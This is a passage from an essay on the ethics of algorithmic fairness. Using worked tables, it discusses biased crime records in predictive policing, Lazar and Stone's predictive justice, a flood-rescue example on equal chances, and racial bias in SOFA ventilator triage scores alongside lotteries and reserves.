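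Criminal records are a harder case than these, and they matter more because courts rely on them heavily. Loi and colleagues think the link between past convictions and future crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination. Eidelson thinks it would surely emerge even if no injustice had affected who has a record. Part of the link would probably survive, since some people are more impulsive or violent than others under any conditions, but we have no data on how much. Loi and colleagues reject evidence if its predictive value depends at least in part on unjust policies, a standard that almost any social fact would fail. It would be more useful to ask how much of the evidence's predictive value would remain without those policies.

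Hellman's approach to uncertainty fits that better. She says a decision-maker should act on the best available evidence, and that the more likely a decision is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. A judge could likewise give a conviction less weight the more its predictive value seems to come from poverty or biased policing, without having to decide whether it passes.

The test can also hide the simpler problem that the records may be wrong. Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, note that police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although Black and white people use drugs at roughly the same rate. A police force can establish this measurement bias by comparing arrests with health surveys, without imagining another society. Patrols can make the bias worse, because officers record more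 crime where they patrol, and the force then uses those records to send more officers there.

### Are patrols a burden or a benefit?

Reports of violent crime are less vulnerable to this problem because victims often make them. Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, with 10 violent crimes a month in district a and 50 in district b. The police have 12 patrols. Each month, each patrol prevents one violent crime and needlessly stops five innocent people.

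| Patrols (a, b) | Crimes prevented (a, b) | Innocent people stopped (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10, in proportion to crime | 2 and 10 | 10 and 50 |
| 6 and 6, equal rates | 6 and 6 | 30 and 30 |

Moving to equal rates spares 20 people in district b a needless stop and exposes four others there to violence. Whether that is good for the district depends on how bad the stops are. A shopkeeper who has been robbed twice and a teenager whom officers have searched six times may reasonably disagree about this.

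Loi and colleagues mention the argument that both their programs benefit minority residents by reducing crime, but they treat patrols mainly as a burden. In a footnote they allow that police can be supportive if they act like helpful neighbours, and that there would then be less reason to object to using the crime records. But a patrol usually protects some residents and burdens others. If the records fail the test, that is a reason against sending the patrol insofar as it burdens residents and a reason for sending it insofar as it helps them, so the test can't settle the matter until someone has worked out which effect is larger.

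The police could also change the effects by stopping fewer innocent people. If officers stopped one innocent person a month instead of five, the proportional plan would prevent the same 12 crimes with only 10 needless stops in district b, fewer than under equal rates with the old methods. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) suggests encouraging this through legal liability. Marginalised groups now bear the harm when a program wrongly rates them as high-risk. Making the program's supplier, or sometimes the decision-maker, liable for that harm would give them a reason to reduce the errors.

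### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a prediction can itself be unjust, apart from what institutions do with it. Under their principle, a model is just only if its developers can't improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They give the example of exam invigilation software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. The injustice is greater if the poor performance was easy to avoid, if its cause is itself objectionable, or if a powerful organisation endorses the model.

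The principle doesn't require equal acceptance rates. A lender that could foresee every repayment would satisfy it even if it lent to twice as many people in one group as in the other. The principle doesn't require equal accuracy either, since some differences in accuracy are innocent. Lazar and Stone consider the difference in Hedden's coin example innocent because the people in the two rooms have suffered no injustice and have nothing at stake.

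They keep prediction separate from decision partly to avoid circular reasoning. An institution can't justify a decision by pointing to a prediction that engineers adjusted to produce that decision. They also worry that engineers who build their own idea of a just society into a model may bypass the democratic process. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* similarly treats fairness as a property of predictions and justice as a property of the rule for allocating things. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* puts more weight on the decision. It defends medical programs that work better for disadvantaged patients than for others, provided that the final decisions doctors make with the programs' help are fair.

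Loi and colleagues object that predictive justice can't explain the difference between crime records and cameras, because police use both in the same unjust society. The objection is fair if the two programs are equally accurate, though Lazar and Stone were not trying to explain that difference. In practice, predictive justice would often favour the cameras, because a program trained on skewed arrests performs worse for the people it wrongly flags, and its developers could avoid this with better data.

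For the scarce drug, better predictions could even work against the third patient. A hospital that recorded housing problems more accurately would become better at predicting which poor patients will miss their appointments. If it used the predictions to refuse them the drug, it would turn away more of the patients whom a bus fare and a fridge could have helped. It could instead use the same predictions to decide where to send its support workers. Lazar and Stone accept that just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions.

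## Flood rescue and ventilators: equal chances when not everyone can be saved

According to the injustice rule, only injustice can justify equal acceptance rates. Hertweck and colleagues test this half of the rule with the example of a flood that endangers two groups whom nobody has treated unjustly. Unlike the therapy in their first counterexample, rescue helps everyone who gets it, but not everyone can be rescued.

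An emergency service uses drones to try to save people from drowning in a flooded city and its suburbs. Most members of group a live in the city, and most members of group b live in the suburbs. A program sends the drones wherever they are likely to save the most lives. Because a flight to the crowded city is much more likely to end in a rescue, the program sends drones to the suburbs only after saving a large proportion of the people in the city. In Hertweck and colleagues' version, members of group a are about ten times as likely to be rescued as members of group b.

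They argue that everyone needs rescue equally, and that in matters of life and death nobody is responsible for not living somewhere crowded. Since neither need, merit nor responsibility can justify giving one group a better chance of rescue, both groups should have the same chance.

### A hundred flights

Suppose the flood has stranded 1,000 people in each place and the service has time for 100 flights. A city flight saves 0.5 people on average, and a suburban flight saves 0.25.

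| Flights (city, suburbs) | Saved in the city | Saved in the suburbs | Total saved | Chance of rescue (city, suburbs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% and 0% |
| 75 and 25 | 37.5 | 6.3 | 43.8 | 3.8% and 0.6% |
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 2.5% and 1.3% |
| 33 and 67 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 1.7% and 1.7% |

If the service divides its flights evenly, people in the city are still twice as likely to be rescued, because each flight there saves twice as many people. To equalise the chances, the service has to send two thirds of its flights to the suburbs. About 33 people then survive, compared with 50 if every flight went to the city. For each person saved in the suburbs, two people in the city die who could have been saved.

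Giving everyone an equal chance would sacrifice fewer lives if fewer people were stranded in the suburbs, which is likely in a thinly populated area. With 200 people there instead of 1,000, the service could give everyone a chance of about 3.6% by sending 71 flights to the city and 29 to the suburbs, saving about 43 people.

Equalising the chances isn't levelling down, because people in the suburbs gain. It also satisfies maximin, since any other division of the flights leaves one group with a chance below 1.7%.

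### Removing injustice from the case

Hertweck and colleagues then remove each condition of the injustice rule. To remove equal potential, they suppose people are born with a disposition to live in cities or in suburbs. They also suppose nobody is pressured to live in either place, which removes life's bias. The case for rescuing people in the suburbs seems just as strong as if they had been pressured.

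Even if circumstances influence where people live, those circumstances may be just. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows that a mild preference for neighbours from one's own group can eventually separate two groups. Hertweck and colleagues assume that this preference is innate and not caused by injustice. There is no measurement bias either.

The fact that someone chose to live on a quiet suburban street years before the flood is a poor reason to let them drown. The argument that people in the suburbs should accept the consequences of their choice would be more plausible if they had ignored a clear warning to leave before the flood.

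The argument supports each stranded person's claim to an equal chance, including the few members of group a who live in the suburbs. This is slightly different from parity between groups. The program could achieve parity by favouring group b's members in the city, while most people in the suburbs still had no hope of rescue. Giving everyone the same chance wherever they live produces parity as a by-product.

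### The utilitarian objection

Utilitarians would send every drone to the city, because that saves 17 more lives. They could add that people who didn't know where they would be when the flood came would prefer this plan, since it gives them a 2.5% chance of rescue instead of 1.7%. But the people in the flood do know where they are, and the plan gives those in the suburbs no chance of rescue.

Hertweck and colleagues reply that any non-utilitarian idea of fairness will sometimes conflict with saving the most lives. They treat the number of lives saved as a matter of efficiency, which a sound procedure should balance against fairness. The best program would therefore save fewer lives than it could, to make the chances of rescue more equal, though not fully equal. The two middle rows of the table are compromises of this kind, but Hertweck and colleagues don't say how to choose between them.

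They concede that this example is "not as robust" as their first. Every way of dividing the flights gives someone a reason to object, whereas no child in the clinic had a claim against the perfect predictor.

The compromise also weakens the conclusion. The injustice rule concerns when to enforce parity, but the program they recommend doesn't reach parity. They can still say that parity should be used because they count partial enforcement as enforcement. The example shows that there can be a reason to move towards equal rates without past injustice, but not that the rates should be fully equal.

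### What can justify an unequal chance

A theory that Loi helped to develop inspired the flood example. The theory, which Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, divides a person's features into those for which we may hold her accountable and those for which we may not. Her advantage is what she gets minus what she is due based on the features for which she is accountable. Under the theory, people who are equally accountable should have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their other features.

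Like the framework behind the cancer example, Heidari and colleagues' framework yields statistical parity if everyone is due the same and the positive decision is itself the benefit. They leave it to society to decide which features belong in which category.

A later principle, fair equality of chances, extends the idea to anything that might justify inequality, such as need, desert or responsibility. Write J for the justifying feature and U for a person's utility. For every value j, the principle requires

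average U among members of a with J = j equals average U among members of b with J = j

People with equal claims may still fare differently because of luck. If people born on odd dates happen to do better, that may be unjust to the others, but the procedure isn't unfair in this sense. It becomes unfair when the luck favours a group that matters in social life, such as a race or sex.

In the flood, everyone needs rescue equally, so everyone has the same justifying features (J). The condition then applies to whole groups, and it becomes statistical parity if rescue is worth the same to everyone. This requires no history of injustice. But the principle doesn't determine which features are justifying, so a utilitarian could propose that being easy to save is one.

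That is unconvincing in the flood, where two people gain equally from rescue and differ only in how many flights it takes to save them. It is more plausible in a hospital, where patients differ in how likely treatment is to save them.

### Scoring patients for ventilators

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American states and hospitals planned how to ration ventilators. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021) is a model policy whose main aims are to save lives and promote equitable access. A triage team, separate from the treating doctors, gives everyone who needs critical care a score from 1 to 8. Patients with lower scores have priority.

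Most plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It scores the failure of six systems from 0 to 4 each: lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain. The worst possible total is 24. The plans grouped the totals into tiers, and a hospital that ran short of ventilators would give them first to patients in the highest-priority tier.

Miller, Han and colleagues tested three such plans in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), using the records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table shows how many patients in each plan's top tier died in hospital.

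| Plan from | Scores in the top tier | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The score therefore made Black patients look sicker than they were. Part of the error came from the kidney points, which depend on creatinine, the substance that also caused problems in the kidney equations.

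Under the Pennsylvania plan, 68.0% of white patients and 66.9% of Black patients were in the top tier, so an audit for statistical parity would have found almost nothing wrong. Equal rates can hide measurement bias if one group's patients are healthier than their scores suggest.

### Adjusting the score

Miller and colleagues estimated that letting Black patients qualify with scores two points higher would equalise the odds of death among those who qualified. In a severe shortage, this change would move 15.6% of Black patients' stays into the Pennsylvania plan's top tier.

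This adjustment probably goes too far for patients near the cut-off. Based on the study's counts, 9.4% of the Black patients who would move up died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores of 6 or 7. Mortality among white patients rose to 16.6% at a score of 8, so the racial gap was equivalent to less than one SOFA point. These raw figures don't include Miller and colleagues' adjustment for differences between hospitals. Still, equalizing the average risk among everyone who qualifies doesn't equalize it for the last patients admitted. A Black patient with a score of 7 would go ahead of a white patient with a score of 6 who might well have a better chance of survival.

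A better score could avoid the need for separate cut-offs. *Equitably allocating resources during crises* compared SOFA with a score based mainly on laboratory tests in 113,158 patients. Given a random patient who died and a random survivor, the laboratory score ranked the one who died as higher risk about 76% of the time, compared with about 68% for SOFA. But a later review of the evidence by Riviello and colleagues reported that both scores estimated the level of risk less accurately for Black patients.

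*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* found that adding age to SOFA also made the score match actual deaths better among white, Black and Hispanic patients, though disparities remained. Each decade of life raised the risk of death by as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Black patients in Miller and colleagues' sample were nearly eight years younger than white patients on average, which is worth about two points on this estimate. Age can't be the whole explanation, since a smaller gap remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

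### When the score is right but the patients are sicker

Scores can also disadvantage a group without being wrong. In spring 2020, six Boston-area hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out, which never happened. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the scores of 498 patients. The hospitals combined SOFA with a judgement of how long the patient would otherwise live. They had first used the patient's other illnesses in place of that judgement, but Massachusetts revised its guidelines after critics objected that such illnesses are more common among minorities and disabled people.

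The hospitals would have put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. The scores predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients were much more likely to have Covid-19, and Riviello and colleagues think they were sicker overall when they arrived. If so, the gap came from life's bias, much of it probably unjust, rather than from measurement bias. This evidence is weak because only 12 Black patients were in the lowest group.

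The dispute is then about whether a hospital can justify giving patients a lower chance of treatment because they are less likely to survive. A patient who is unlikely to survive loses less by going without a ventilator, and someone else would probably gain more from it. Organ failure would predict death even in a just society, so a hospital that uses it is not relying on a pattern that exists only because of injustice. But Riviello and colleagues warn that even an accurate score can prolong the effects of racism if racism made people sicker. Each patient also needs the ventilator to live, just as each person in the flood needs rescue. The considerations on both sides have weight, which again points towards a compromise.

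### What a lottery would cost

A lottery is the simplest way to give everyone an equal chance. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say it appeals because it treats patients as moral equals and decides impartially. First come, first served is also simple but can penalise people who lack transport or distrust hospitals. Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation of eight rationing rules, including these two, using the records of 2,365 New York patients. They plan to publish the survival results separately.

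*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared a lottery with five other rules using 3,707 admissions at hospitals around Rochester, New York. The simulation assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone without one died. The table shows how many more lives each rule saved per 1,000 patients than the lottery did.

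| Rule | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients first | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 26.3 |
| SOFA score alone | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| New York (three SOFA tiers) | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Maryland (SOFA tiers and severe illnesses) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

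Every rule saved more lives than the lottery in every racial group, because it directed more ventilators to patients who would survive. Patients with poor scores still lose the chance a lottery would have given them.

Age-based rules helped Black and Hispanic patients most because they were younger than white patients on average. These rules may be illegal in the United States, since they discriminate by age. The benefits might also differ elsewhere. White patients in this sample had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, whereas *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found the reverse at Yale's hospitals.

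Herington and colleagues say that choosing New York's rule over the others is a classic case of levelling down, because it keeps the groups nearly equal by giving up large gains for Black and Hispanic patients. That is a little too strong, because white patients do better under New York's rule than under any other, with about nine more lives saved per 1,000 than if younger patients came first.

The Boston figures are also evidence against a lottery. If the hospitals had been 30 ventilators short for the 244 patients who needed them, rationing by score would have caused an estimated 8 deaths and a lottery 23. In a shortage of 140, the figures were 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger shortage, rationing by score would have caused proportionally more deaths among Black patients (18 of 41) than among the others (58 of 203), but Riviello and colleagues found no sign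 that a lottery consistently helped any racial group.

A triage score that predicts survival badly can lose its advantage over a lottery. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied New York's rule to 674 patients from the spring 2020 surge. Of the patients who would have lost or never received a ventilator, 44.4% would have survived with one, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received a reallocated ventilator. A score that picks patients who are less likely to live can't justify giving anyone a worse chance of getting a ventilator.

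### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators for 100 patients from group a and 100 from group b. With a ventilator, patients in moderate condition have a 0.9 chance of survival and those in severe condition a 0.5 chance. Without one, everyone dies. Because of injustice, only 40 patients in group b are in moderate condition, compared with 60 in group a.

| Rule | Ventilators (a, b) | Survivors in a | Survivors in b | Total |
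|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chances first | 60 and 40 | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Lottery | 50 and 50 | 37 | 33 | 70 |
| Half reserved for each group, best chances first within it | 50 and 50 | 45 | 41 | 86 |
| Equal chance of survival for both groups | 47 and 53 | 42 | 42 | 85 |

The lottery and the reserve both satisfy statistical parity, but both groups are worse off under the lottery. Group b is even worse off under the lottery than it would be without parity. Compared with no parity, the reserve saves nine fewer people in group a and five more in group b. People who think that only the total number of lives saved matters will reject the reserve, while others may accept saving four fewer people to make the chances more equal.

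Equal ventilator rates don't give the groups equal chances of living, because the patients in group b are sicker. The allocation in the last row does give them equal chances of living, and it is the closest equivalent to equal chances of rescue in the flood.

Miller and colleagues describe reserves as a way to take structural disadvantage into account. For example, a hospital would set aside ventilators for people from disadvantaged postcodes and rank patients within each category but not between categories. Organ donation and school voucher programmes have used similar systems.

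A tie-breaker would lead to fewer deaths. If the hospital had only 80 ventilators and gave them all to patients in moderate condition, it would have to choose among 100 people. A lottery would on average give 48 ventilators to group a and 32 to group b. If the hospital favoured group b, it could give each group 40, and 72 people would be expected to survive either way. The National Academies' plan for Covid-19 vaccines used neighbourhoods as a tie-breaker. Among people with equal priority, it favoured those from areas that ranked as more vulnerable on 15 measures, including unemployment and disability. Such a rule helps only when there are ties, so it can be used more often in plans with broad tiers.

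Hospitals could instead improve the scores of patients from deprived areas by a point. They would have less control over the result than with a reserve, because the number of patients who moved up would depend on who arrived. A deprivation weight can be a response to present conditions, such as crowded housing, that make people sicker during a pandemic, so it needn't be compensation for past wrongs.

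Weighting by neighbourhood avoids setting separate cut-offs by race, but it may not help the same people. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas had priority scores similar to everyone else's. A neighbourhood weight would therefore have raised the priority of some patients whose scores hadn't put them at a disadvantage, and missed low-priority Black patients in better-off areas. If the problem is that SOFA misjudges Black patients, a more accurate score is a more direct remedy, and it doesn't require saving fewer people.

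The size of a reserve also matters, and it depends on whom the hospital counts, just as equal rates for kidneys depended on whom the network counted. Suppose group b makes up 30% of the population but half of the patients, because it has caught the disease more often. If the hospital reserves 30 of its 100 ventilators for group b and lets group b's patients compete only for those, they get about 20 fewer than they would in a lottery that ignored groups. The hospital should base the reserve on group b's share of the people who need a ventilator, and let group b's patients compete for the remaining ventilators too.
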